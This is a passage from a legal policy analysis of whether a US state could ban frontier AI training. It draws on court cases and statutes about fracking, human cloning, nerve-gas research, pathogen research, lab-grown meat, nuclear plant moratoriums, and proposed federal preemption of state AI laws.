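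A threshold measured in water also gave drillers a reason to use methods that need little of it. The 2020 statute therefore paused fracking with propane gel until the environmental department finished a study of its effects, and in 2024 the legislature banned fracking with carbon dioxide. The example statute's threshold of 10^25 operations would have the same weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. A legislature would have to keep adjusting the number.

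The propane freeze has no deadline. The plaintiffs in *Woodward v. Lefton* say that after six years the department has not begun the study. That is an opponent's account, but it points to a danger of banning something "until" more is known, which is that the ban removes much of the pressure to find out. In Maryland and New York, a temporary freeze became a permanent ban. A pause in AI training that is meant to be temporary should include a date or a test for lifting it, though what happened in Vermont suggests that even that may not be decisive.

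### Lawsuits that never reached the question

The best-documented lawsuits all come from New York, and so far courts have decided them based on who may sue and where. The first suits came before the ban, when the Joint Landowners Coalition of New York and the trustee of Norse Energy, a bankrupt drilling company, sued to force the state to finish its review. A trial judge, Roger McDonough, dismissed both cases in July 2014, as AlterNet's *New York Court Dismisses Pro-Fracking Lawsuits* (2014) reported. He held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue.

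New York's highest court upheld fracking bans in the towns of Dryden and Middlefield. Crowell & Moring's *New York's Highest Court Upholds Local Zoning Control of Fracking* describes the dispute, which was about whether a state oil and gas law prevented towns from banning fracking. The court treated the bans as zoning and let them stand. People sometimes cite the ruling as a judgment on fracking bans in general, but it did not decide how much evidence of harm a statewide ban requires.

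The first challenge to the statewide ban came from David Morabito, a lawyer who owned land in western New York. He wrote to the environmental commissioner asking to frack his property, and an official replied that the prohibition applied to everyone. Morabito sued in state court, claiming that the ban was arbitrary and denied him due process. In *Matter of Morabito v Martens*, Justice Mulvey (2017) wrote for an appeals court that Morabito lacked standing because he had not applied for a permit, had no concrete plans and had no agreement with a drilling company, so he was in the same position as any other landowner in the state. The court called his remaining arguments "academic" and did not consider them.

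Morabito and his wife then sued in federal court, claiming that the ban was an irrational restriction on their property and that it amounted to a taking, a restriction so severe that the state must pay for it. In June 2018 the judge dismissed the case under the Eleventh Amendment, which generally prevents private people from suing a state in federal court without its consent. The couple had also tried to add a request for an order against the ban, a kind of request the amendment does not always forbid, but the judge refused because the state courts had already decided that Morabito lacked standing.

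The couple objected that nobody had ever ruled on their actual claim. In August 2018 the US District Court for the Western District of New York acknowledged this but held that it made no difference. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed in *Morabito v. State of New York* (2020), an order that sets no precedent, and said the state courts had ruled only on standing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (Mealey's, 2020), which was not a ruling on the merits either.

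A stronger case is pending. Thomas Woodward and his father, Madison, bought 164 acres in Delaware County in 2011, during the moratorium. They sold the surface in 2019 but kept the gas rights. In April 2026 they sued three state officials, claiming that the ban has made those rights worthless. Marcellus Drilling News' *New York AG Files Motion to Dismiss Frack Ban "Taking" Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attorney general asked the court in June to dismiss the case, arguing that the Woodwards had sued too late and suffered no harm. Their lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which defends property rights, list the case as active.

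The Woodwards' only constitutional claim is that the state must pay them, and they do not argue that the ban is irrational. One of their lawyers conceded in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Father and son challenge fracking ban as violation of Fifth Amendment rights* (2026) that New York "can choose to leave its energy in the ground", as long as landowners do not bear the cost without compensation. A lawyer's remark in a press release is not binding. But these experienced opponents of the ban could have challenged the state's power to act on uncertain evidence, and they presumably did not because they thought they would lose under rational-basis review.

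An AI developer would get past the obstacles that stopped Morabito. A company with a data center in the state and a scheduled training run could show a concrete injury. It could also avoid the state's immunity by suing the attorney general to block enforcement, as the Woodwards have done. A court would then probably have to decide whether the ban was valid, so New York's record in court is weak evidence that an AI ban would survive. The Supreme Court's decisions on milk jugs, eyeglasses and cable television are better evidence because they reached the merits.

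### What carries over to AI training

A legislature could cite the three uncertainties of New York's Health Department almost unchanged for AI, because nobody knows exactly what form an AI catastrophe would take, how likely it is or how well developers' safeguards would work. But the uncertainty about AI would be harder to resolve. New York could study the water and the people near the thousands of wells that companies had drilled in Pennsylvania, and that research could in principle settle the question. Years of training models without a disaster would be much weaker evidence about the next, more capable model, so a state that waited for sufficient science might wait indefinitely.

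New York's governors could stop fracking without the legislature by withholding the permits drillers needed. Developers do not need a state permit to train a model, so a legislature would have to ban training, as Vermont's and Washington's did with fracking, or first create a permit system. A statutory ban would also be safer in court, because the state would not have to defend an administrative record.

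The harms behind the fracking bans are mostly local, and nobody doubts that a state may protect its own water. Legislators have sometimes considered wider harms too. The first draft of Washington State's ban also mentioned methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, but the legislature cut that passage along with the other findings.

New York's attempt to deal with a worldwide harm directly has so far failed in court. The state passed a law to make fossil-fuel producers pay $75 billion for damage from climate change, and a federal judge struck it down at the end of August (ABC News, *NY's plan to charge fossil-fuel producers $75B for climate change damages*, 2026). The judge held that federal law preempts it and that the Clean Air Act does not authorize a state to set up its own compensation scheme for emissions (Law360, *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Law Blocked*). An AI ban would not conflict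 with the Clean Air Act, and the example statute, like the fracking bans, would only stop an activity inside the state. The ruling is therefore a warning mainly for a state that wants to charge AI companies for risks they create elsewhere.

Unlike a gas deposit, a training run can also be moved to another state. Pennsylvania has wells right up to the New York line, some of them about 25 miles from the Woodwards' land. New York buys much of its gas from Pennsylvania, so its ban has probably done little to reduce fracking nationally. The ban still protects New York's own groundwater from drilling within the state, whatever Pennsylvania does. A training ban would not give a state similar protection if developers moved their training runs elsewhere.

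A developer's ability to relocate would count against a ban in court mainly under stricter state tests like the one in Texas. It would help the state against claims for compensation. A developer can ship its chips to Pennsylvania or rent others there, whereas the Woodwards cannot move their gas, so the developer would find it harder to claim that the ban had destroyed the value of its property.

Maryland and New York banned fracking while a moratorium was still keeping the industry out, so no company had to shut down working shale wells. Pennsylvania already had a large fracking industry by then, and drilling continued there. A ban on AI training would likewise be easiest to pass in a state where no frontier training takes place.

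## What do the bans on human cloning and other risky technologies show?

States have banned some technologies that hardly anyone was using yet. These bans are a closer match for a ban on AI training than the fracking bans, which came after companies had drilled thousands of wells, but courts have reviewed few of them. The most useful decision is *Arthur D. Little* (1985), in which the highest court of Massachusetts let the city of Cambridge ban research on nerve gas. Federal appeals courts have upheld state bans on slaughtering horses for food, and one has rejected part of a challenge to Florida's ban on meat grown from cells. No court appears to have reviewed the statutes against human cloning, dangerous pathogen research or weather modification. These statutes show what legislatures believe they may do, which is weaker evidence than a court's holding.

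### Human cloning

To clone a person, a scientist would remove the nucleus from an egg cell, replace it with the nucleus of a cell taken from that person, and implant the resulting embryo in a womb. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, this way and announced her birth in February 1997. They started with 277 eggs and got one live lamb. This gave legislators a safety argument for a ban, because attempts on humans would probably cause many miscarriages and sick children before anyone produced a healthy one.

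California banned human cloning that same year. Its first law was due to expire on January 1, 2003, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015). After an expert committee studied the subject, the legislature passed a version in 2002 that has no end date and also covers human nuclei placed in animal eggs. The new law lets the state's health department refine by regulation which procedures count as cloning. A legislature that banned AI training could likewise let an agency update a threshold such as 10^25 operations.

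Louisiana also gave its ban an end date and let it lapse in 2003. An end date means a legislature must vote again to keep a ban, and Vermont's fracking ban has no such requirement.

By 2015, 17 states had banned cloning to produce a child, according to The New Atlantis. Ten of them, including California and Illinois, allowed scientists to clone embryos for medical research. The other seven, including Michigan and Virginia, banned that too. The ten states can allow research while banning reproduction because producing a child requires a further visible step, pregnancy. AI training has no such step, since a model's owner can copy and use it as soon as training ends. A training ban therefore works more like the seven stricter laws, which stop the process at the embryo. However, many supporters of those laws objected to destroying embryos, as well as to what might follow.

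The penalties vary widely. A 2003 Congressional Research Service report sorted them into civil, criminal and administrative penalties. Michigan allows up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Virginia imposes a civil penalty of up to $50,000, and California one of up to $1 million for an organization, or more if it profited. The example statute's maximum prison term of five years is within this range, but its maximum fine of $100 million is far above it.

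Congress never passed its own ban on human cloning. Representative Vernon Ehlers of Michigan introduced the first bill within days of the news about Dolly, and it failed, as did all the later ones described in The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Hardly any member defended the cloning of babies. In July 2001 the House voted to outlaw human cloning for any purpose, as the Guttmacher Institute reported the next year, and it did so again in 2003. But many senators wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, in order to protect research. Supporters of a total ban refused to accept that, and neither side had enough votes.

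States acted on cloning when Congress did not. After a company linked to a religious sect claimed, without proof, to have produced a cloned baby, legislators in 21 states introduced 47 cloning bills in the first weeks of 2003, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bills to Ban Human Cloning Multiply in States* (2003). Congress could get stuck on AI in a similar way, because most members might agree that some systems are too dangerous to build but disagree about which research to allow.

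Nobody appears to have challenged a cloning statute in court. No industry stood to lose money, and the federal Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cloning attempts anyway. Some lawyers thought that the bans violated a right to do research or to have children, but they had no client with a laboratory prepared to attempt cloning. The statutes have survived for nearly three decades mainly because no one had a reason to fight them, whereas AI companies would have billions of dollars at stake in a training ban.

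Moral objections also make cloning bans easier to defend than a training ban. A state that considers it wrong to clone a person achieves its aim once nobody does so within its borders. A state that bans training to prevent an AI catastrophe is still exposed to models trained elsewhere. Its legislators could add a moral argument, such as that companies shouldn't risk other people's lives, because the police power extends to morals. But since *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), which struck down a Texas law against gay sex, the Supreme Court has been warier of laws that rest on moral disapproval alone, so a state would be wise to make safety its main argument.

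### Cambridge's pause on gene splicing

In recombinant DNA research, scientists cut genes out of one organism and insert them into another, usually a bacterium. In the mid-1970s some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in June 1976. Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier work, and in July the Cambridge city council called for a three-month halt to experiments in the two highest risk classes.

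Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed the pause, and the council extended it while a board of residents, most of them with no background in the field, questioned experts on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the work under the federal guidelines plus some extra precautions, and the council adopted those terms in an ordinance the next month.

Because the universities complied, no court decided whether the city could have forced them. Still, the episode shows a government stopping research over an unproven danger, investigating it, and letting the work resume within a year. The feared epidemic never came, and Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. Opponents of an AI ban would cite this as proof that people exaggerate the dangers of new technologies. Supporters could answer that the pause did little harm and that biologists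 could study the danger safely, for instance by checking whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Nobody has a comparable way to test an AI model more capable than any that exists.

### The nerve gas case

Cambridge's next fight over research did go to court. Arthur D. Little, a consulting and research company, signed contracts with the Department of Defense in 1982 and 1983 to test small quantities of chemical weapons. It began the tests in the fall of 1983 in a new laboratory within several hundred feet of shops and homes. The research surprised city councilors, who voted unanimously to ban it until a committee could study the risks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nerve-gas testing in Cambridge*. State inspectors had found "excellent safety practices" at the laboratory and a half-liter limit on the nerve agents kept there at one time, as Schmidt reported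 in *Nerve Gas Research Complies With Mass*.

On March 13, 1984, the city's health commissioner prohibited the testing, storage, transportation and disposal of five chemical agents, including sarin and VX, until two studies were complete. A judge blocked enforcement while the case went on. A consulting firm hired by the city then described the hazards but declined to call them acceptable or unacceptable. The city's scientific advisory committee wrote that a release was "unlikely but not impossible", that members of the public might be within range of lethal levels, and that the benefits of the research did not justify the risk. In September the commissioner renewed the ban, though there had been no accident.

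In *Arthur D. Little, Inc. v. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985), the company complained that the city had singled it out without a hearing or findings of fact. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled against it. Chief Justice Edward Hennessey wrote that the regulation applied to every laboratory in Cambridge, even though only one was doing the regulated work, and that officials don't have to hold a hearing or give reasons when they make a general rule. Under this reasoning, a state's training ban would not be a punishment of one company merely because no other company was training large models there.

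The company next argued that the Constitution leaves national defense to the federal government. Hennessey agreed, but found that the ban would have at most a speculative and indirect effect on defense. Nothing made a crowded city uniquely suited to nerve gas research, so the Pentagon could do it elsewhere. The company predicted that other cities would copy the ban until no place was left. Hennessey considered this too hypothetical, since only one other city had looked into the matter and the military could use its own bases.

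He also found no conflict with federal statutes, because none of them promoted private research on chemical weapons or showed that Congress wanted to bar local regulation. The company could not obey the city and also fulfill its Pentagon contracts, but he held that a contract with the government is not federal law and cannot override a local safety rule.

Hennessey judged the evidence by the same lenient test as in *Clover Leaf*, the milk jug case. The experts agreed that a release was possible, so the need for the ban was "fairly debatable", which was enough to satisfy the test. The company had promised to keep smaller quantities on hand than the committee had assumed, but he gave this no weight because the ban also covered other laboratories that had made no such promise. He also rejected a claim under the constitutional clause that protects contracts from state interference, reasoning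 that companies could otherwise sign contracts to escape laws made for the public good.

Justice Neil Lynch, dissenting, pointed out that the city had commissioned its studies only after announcing the ban, and that neither study gave more than a vague idea of how likely an accident was. He wrote that "virtually anything" could be called not impossible. He also objected to giving an unelected commissioner the same deference as a legislature. That objection would not apply to a training ban passed as a statute, but his complaint about vague probabilities would.

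*Arthur D. Little* is the best court precedent for banning research over the risk of an unlikely but deadly accident. It binds only courts in Massachusetts, and the danger in Cambridge was local. According to Hennessey, the city's position was that the research "must be conducted, if at all, outside the city limits". Moving it there would have removed the risk to Cambridge residents, but moving a training run to another state would not remove the risk to residents of the state that banned it.

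The national defense argument could also be stronger against an AI ban, especially from a developer with military contracts. A state with few data centers could answer, as Cambridge did, that the work can be done elsewhere, but that answer would be harder to give for a state with a large share of the country's suitable sites. If the state defended its ban as a model for others to copy, it would also support the company's domino argument that one ban leads to others.

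### Pathogens and the weather

In 2023 Florida banned a kind of research that could, at worst, cause a worldwide disaster. *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (Florida Statutes, 2023) forbids research that is reasonably likely to create a pathogen made more transmissible or more virulent. The ban covers only pathogens that are likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. It also covers research that a federal or state agency determines creates such a pathogen. The state's health department can ask a court to stop violations, but the section sets no prison term. It exempts research funded or conducted before May 11, 2023.

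Florida's law resembles a training ban because it stops scientists from making something that might escape, without requiring proof that any Florida laboratory has ever caused an outbreak. But it defines the forbidden work by its likely result, while the example statute defines it by the number of operations. A legislature could follow Florida's approach and forbid any training reasonably likely to produce a model that could, for example, help build a biological weapon. That would spare harmless models, but developers and prosecutors would have to predict a model's abilities before it existed, and a criminal law that vague would invite a due process challenge. Florida reduces this problem by relying on court orders instead of prison.

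A leak from a Florida laboratory would probably infect Floridians first, so the state has an ordinary local interest in preventing one. But a model trained in Florida might not harm Floridians first. Nobody appears to have challenged the pathogen law on the ground that it also protects people in other places.

Few researchers would have reason to challenge a state ban on risky life sciences research, because other rules would still restrict their work. The University of Florida's *United States Government (USG) Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* forbids all work there with Risk Group 4 agents, the most dangerous class, and requires an assessment under federal policy for other risky research. AI developers face no comparable federal barrier, so a state training ban would be their main obstacle.

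Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned releasing substances into the air to change the weather, the temperature or the intensity of sunlight. These laws cover cloud seeding, which aims to produce rain, and the proposed spraying of reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. Florida made violations a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000.

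Planetary cooling is like AI training in that one operator could affect everyone, including residents of a state that bans it. Legislators banned it anyway. But the bans disrupted almost nothing, since nobody in Tennessee was doing it, and some supporters were thinking of "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. Under *Beach*, the unknown side effects of planetary cooling would be reason enough to uphold the laws. No court appears to have reviewed either law.

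### Lab-grown meat and horse slaughter

Several judges have considered Florida's ban on cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. The 2024 law makes it a misdemeanor to sell the meat or to manufacture it for sale. Florida Senate's *2024 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2024) says the law leaves research alone, which makes it almost the reverse of the pathogen ban. Governor Ron DeSantis said "we will save our beef" when he signed it, as quoted in Florida Governor's Office's *Governor DeSantis Signs Legislation to Keep Lab Grown Meat Out of Florida* (2024).

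Upside Foods, a California company that grows chicken from cells, sued over Florida's ban on its product. It had federal approval to sell the chicken, and a federal poultry law bars states from adding their own requirements on ingredients or on a plant's "premises, facilities and operations". In March, Judge Brasher (2026) held for a federal appeals court, in *Upside Foods Inc versus Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, that this law probably does not override the ban. Florida had banned the product without telling Upside how to make it, and federal rules on how to make a product do not oblige a state to allow it.

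That helps a state answer the claim that federal oversight of a technology amounts to permission. But Brasher stressed that Florida's law did not directly regulate what happens inside Upside's plant, which is in another state. A training ban would directly regulate operations inside a data center. If Congress passed an AI law with similar wording, a developer would have a better argument than Upside had.

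In its *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida let Upside proceed with its other claim, that the ban violates the dormant Commerce Clause. The law's text treats local and outside producers alike, but Upside says that all cultivated meat comes from outside Florida, so the ban keeps out a competitor of Florida's ranchers. The judge found this plausible and thought that officials' statements about protecting local agriculture strengthened it. If Upside proves discrimination, Florida will have to show that it has no other way to achieve a legitimate aim, which is far harder than passing rational-basis review.

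The claim was still pending after the March appeal, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell Cultured Meat*. The same is true in Texas, one of seven states with such a ban, where a federal judge in January left the ban in force but let a similar claim proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Lab-Grown Meat Can Continue, but So Can Challenge* (2026).

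The example statute should avoid this problem because it doesn't keep any product out of the state. A ban on selling or using frontier models might not, especially if its sponsors had promised to protect local workers or software companies from AI developed outside the state.

The horse slaughter cases fit a training ban better, because they concern production inside the state. In 2007 Illinois banned the slaughter of horses for human consumption, which shut down the plant of Cavel International, an exporter of horse meat. The company sued and lost in a federal appeals court in *Cavel International v. Madigan* (2007), even though its plant operated under federal meat inspection. Another federal appeals court had upheld a similar Texas law earlier that year. The Florida judge distinguished the Illinois ban from the meat ban because the Illinois ban had not benefited any local business, which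 would also be true of the example statute.

Cavel's case is a modern counterpart to *Kidd*, the Iowa distillery case of 1888. Unlike the cloning and weather laws, Illinois's ban on horse slaughter closed a working business that sold all its products outside the state. Judge Richard Posner also addressed the possibility that the slaughter would move elsewhere, writing that the ban could stand even if no horse lived longer because of it, since a state may express disgust at what people do with dead animals. A state that banned AI training purely for safety could not use that argument and would have to rely on *Clover Leaf* instead.

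## What do the limits on new nuclear plants show, and could federal law override an AI ban?

Nuclear power is the most misleading of the three comparisons for a ban on AI training, even though about ten states still restrict new plants. Congress took charge of radiation safety decades ago, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new plants only because it accepted that the state's concern was economic. Congress has not taken charge of AI safety, so danger is the best reason a state could give for banning frontier training. If Congress did take charge, that reason could lead courts to strike down the ban.

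No federal law in force today would override the example statute. Members of Congress have proposed several that might. One proposal would void the ban outright, while another would probably protect it.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can expressly preempt state law by writing a statute that bars states from making certain laws. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Bullock (2025) notes in *AI Federalism* that the Act left most state aviation law alone, including airport zoning.

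A court then has to decide whether a state law falls within the words Congress used, and the distinctions can be fine. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the federal meat inspection law overrode California's rules on how slaughterhouses treat pigs that cannot walk. California compared its rules to the bans on horse slaughter that appeals courts had upheld. Justice Elena Kagan answered that a horse slaughter ban keeps horses from reaching the slaughterhouse, whereas California's rules governed what happened inside.

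Courts can infer field preemption without such a clause when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. A state law in an occupied field is void even if it is consistent with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that punished immigrants for failing to carry federal registration papers, which was already a federal crime.

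Conflict preemption occurs when nobody can obey both state and federal law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The second kind is more dangerous for a training ban, because judges have to decide what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag argued that Honda should have installed one. Federal safety rules at the time let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection. The justices held, five to four, that a state could not in effect require airbags, because federal officials had deliberately preserved that choice.

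Courts usually start by assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power unless it made that purpose clear. That assumption helps a state most when Congress has been silent, as it is now on AI training.

### California's moratorium

Nuclear power is the standard example of a field occupied by federal law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private companies under federal licenses. A 1959 amendment let states take over some regulation of radioactive materials, but not of reactors. It also preserved the states' power to "regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

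In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities sued, arguing in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) that the moratorium was a safety rule and that only the federal government could make such rules.

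Justice Byron White agreed with them about the law. He wrote that the federal government controlled the safety of nuclear plants, and that a state moratorium based on safety "falls squarely within the prohibited field". States kept their traditional authority over whether they needed more power plants, what kind to build, and what customers would pay.

White then upheld the moratorium because California had a financial explanation for it. Plants store their spent fuel on site, and a plant may have to shut down if its storage fills up and there is nowhere to send the fuel. Customers would then pay for an idle reactor and for replacement electricity. A legislative committee had described this risk in a report, and White accepted that the law was meant to avoid it. He declined to look for a hidden safety motive, since legislators vote for a bill for different reasons. He also thought the search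 pointless, because California could have stopped new plants anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds.

The utilities made two other arguments that have counterparts for AI. They said that the moratorium contradicted the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had decided that it was safe to keep licensing plants before the waste problem was solved. White replied that the commission had found only that plants were safe enough to build, which did not settle whether building them was wise. The utilities also said that the moratorium frustrated Congress's wish to promote nuclear power. White answered that Congress had not wanted to promote it regardless of the consequences, and had left states enough authority to slow or stop it. An AI developer with federal safety approval could expect a similar reply if Congress preserved the states' authority in similar words, but perhaps not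 otherwise.

Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but not with White's view of safety. Blackmun thought Congress had reserved only the question of how to build and run a plant safely, leaving states free to refuse one, even out of fear of an accident. The Court did not need to settle this, since the moratorium survived either way. But White's view has guided the lower courts, and it makes the nuclear bans poor support for the claim that states may ban what they consider too dangerous.

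### Another word for safety

In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws because it didn't believe the state's economic explanation for them. The laws, passed in 2005 and 2006, would have closed the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant in 2012 unless the legislature voted to let it continue. The plant's owner, Entergy, sued, and the courts examined the legislative record, including recordings of committee meetings. Legislators and their advisers knew that they could not regulate safety, and some had talked about finding another word for it. Peter Shumlin, the governor named in the case, had signed Vermont's fracking ban in 2012, but nobody could challenge that law on the ground that its real purpose was safety.

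Rational-basis review under *Beach*, the cable television case, lets a state's lawyers defend a law with a reason that no legislator had in mind. But in a field preemption case like the nuclear one, a court may look at the legislature's actual reason. A state that bans AI training today will almost certainly fill its record with testimony about catastrophe, as it should under current law. If Congress later reserved AI safety to a federal agency, the agency's lawyers or a developer could use that record as evidence that the ban is preempted.

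The justices returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) and disagreed. Virginia had banned uranium mining in the 1980s, shortly after prospectors found what is now the largest known deposit in the country. Federal law doesn't regulate uranium mining on private land, but it does regulate the next two steps, milling the ore and storing the radioactive waste, called tailings. The company that wanted to mine the deposit said Virginia had banned mining because it feared the milling and tailings, and the case proceeded on the assumption that this was true.

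Virginia won by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, objected to examining legislators' motives at all. He argued that it would have lawyers questioning legislators under oath, and that two states with identical statutes could get opposite results because their legislators had said different things. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, found that discussion unnecessary because mining lay outside the federal field, whatever Virginia's reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito, dissented, arguing that a state may not use a subject it controls to indirectly regulate one it doesn't.

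*Virginia Uranium* would not protect the example statute if Congress reserved the safety of AI training to the federal government, because the statute forbids training itself. It resembles California's ban on building nuclear plants more than Virginia's ban on mining uranium. Gorsuch distinguished the California case on much the same ground, so a court could still ask about motive. A state would do better to regulate something further upstream, such as the electricity supply or the construction of large data centers. Under either Gorsuch's or Ginsburg's reasoning, such a law would probably stand even if everyone knew its supporters feared AI. But it would also stop far more than frontier training, since data centers run most of the internet, and a state may not want that.

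### How the nuclear limits have lasted

The remaining state limits vary. Minnesota forbids its regulators to approve any new nuclear plant. California and several other states set conditions on waste disposal, and California's remains unmet because the federal government has never opened a permanent repository for spent fuel. Hawaii requires a two-thirds vote of both houses of its legislature. New York's statute covers only Long Island.

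Several states have dropped their limits in the past decade, including Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors under a law signed in December 2023, and its legislature voted in 2025 to allow large ones too. Legislators changed their minds because they wanted reliable, carbon-free electricity and, more recently, because data centers were driving up demand. So far, the fracking bans have lasted better than these moratoriums. A state's ban on AI training might last only while its voters think they are giving up little by keeping it.

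### What the president can do alone

The current administration has tried to stop state AI laws without waiting for Congress. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists three tactics: attempts at federal preemption, an executive order directing agencies to challenge state rules, and political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

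Executive Order 14365 led to the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considers onerous, and called for a legislative proposal that would preempt them. The order cannot void a state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties.

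The Supreme Court applied that limit to a more sympathetic order in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States violated the rights of Mexican prisoners, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider their cases. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because the treaties did not have the force of domestic law without an act of Congress, and the president could not give them that force. Bush could at least cite a treaty, while the current administration has only its preference for lighter regulation of AI.

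Critics made this point before the president signed the order. In *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one noted that the Justice Department ordinarily intervenes when Congress has set a clear federal standard. The draft order would have had the department argue preemption without one.

In practice the department has made other arguments. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which covers decisions such as hiring and lending, the department intervened on xAI's side. It argued that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause by pushing companies to treat people differently by race or sex. That argument would not work against the example statute, which has nothing to do with how a model treats people. The department would have to rely on the dormant Commerce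 Clause, where the example statute is fairly safe, or on the federal government's role in defense and foreign affairs.

The order also told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when a state law that makes AI models alter truthful answers conflicts with federal law. The theory is that a developer who complies would be deceiving its customers. The commission proposed a statement in July 2026. Even if it becomes final, the statement would only explain how the commission reads its statute, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means. The theory also doesn't fit the example statute, because a company that never trains a model has no answers to alter.

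ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly passing the kind of laws the president had warned them against. Trump signed another order that month setting up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, but companies have no federal duty to take part, so the program gives a court little basis for finding a conflict with a state ban.

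### A House draft that would void the ban

Congress can override state AI laws, though the president cannot. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing nearly any state law that regulated AI. Bullock recounts that its supporters cut it to five years, renamed it a temporary pause and exempted generally applicable laws before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Even with those changes, the moratorium would have blocked enforcement of the example statute, which singles out AI by name.

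In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it combined federal safety rules for large developers with a three-year limit on state laws. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes wording that would bar states from establishing, keeping or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". State laws about what happens after a company deploys a model would remain valid.

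This text would void the example statute for three years, because the statute regulates only training, the central step in developing a model. A state could argue that prohibiting is different from regulating, as Kagan distinguished horse slaughter bans from rules for slaughterhouses. But she was interpreting a law about the operation of slaughterhouses, and a ban on training applies directly to the activity that the draft would protect.

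The June draft would also have reversed the usual advice to a cautious state. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a ban on training inside the state is much safer than a ban on selling or using models trained elsewhere. The draft would have voided the ban on training, while a ban on using certain models might have survived as a law about deployment. A state determined to act would have had to choose the ban more likely to fail under the dormant Commerce Clause.

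Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the draft, saying in a statement that it would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

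### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause over seven weeks of feedback, as Capitol Releases reported, and on July 23 introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the preemption clause, would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, audits and other outside checks, and the reporting of safety incidents. The bill would regulate the same three areas, so the clause largely fits Bullock's 2025 argument that preemption should be about as broad as the federal rules that accompany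 it.

The example statute would probably survive section 9(b), because a duty not to train is not a duty to disclose, to submit to an audit or to report an incident. The clause does cover obligations on developers, including companies below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, since the bill defines developers to include anyone who trains a model. But the sponsors' explanation of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), supports the narrower reading. It describes the clause as aimed at closely related state safety laws, such as those of California, New York and Illinois, which are mainly about transparency and reporting.

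A developer could reasonably point to the bill's list of state powers that it leaves alone. The list preserves state regulation of AI use only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". The developer could argue that Congress would have had no reason to add that condition if states were free to ban training altogether. The state could answer that the condition limits an exception, and an exception cannot forbid what the main clause permits. The state's reading fits the text better, though a judge who thought a patchwork of state bans absurd might prefer the developer's.

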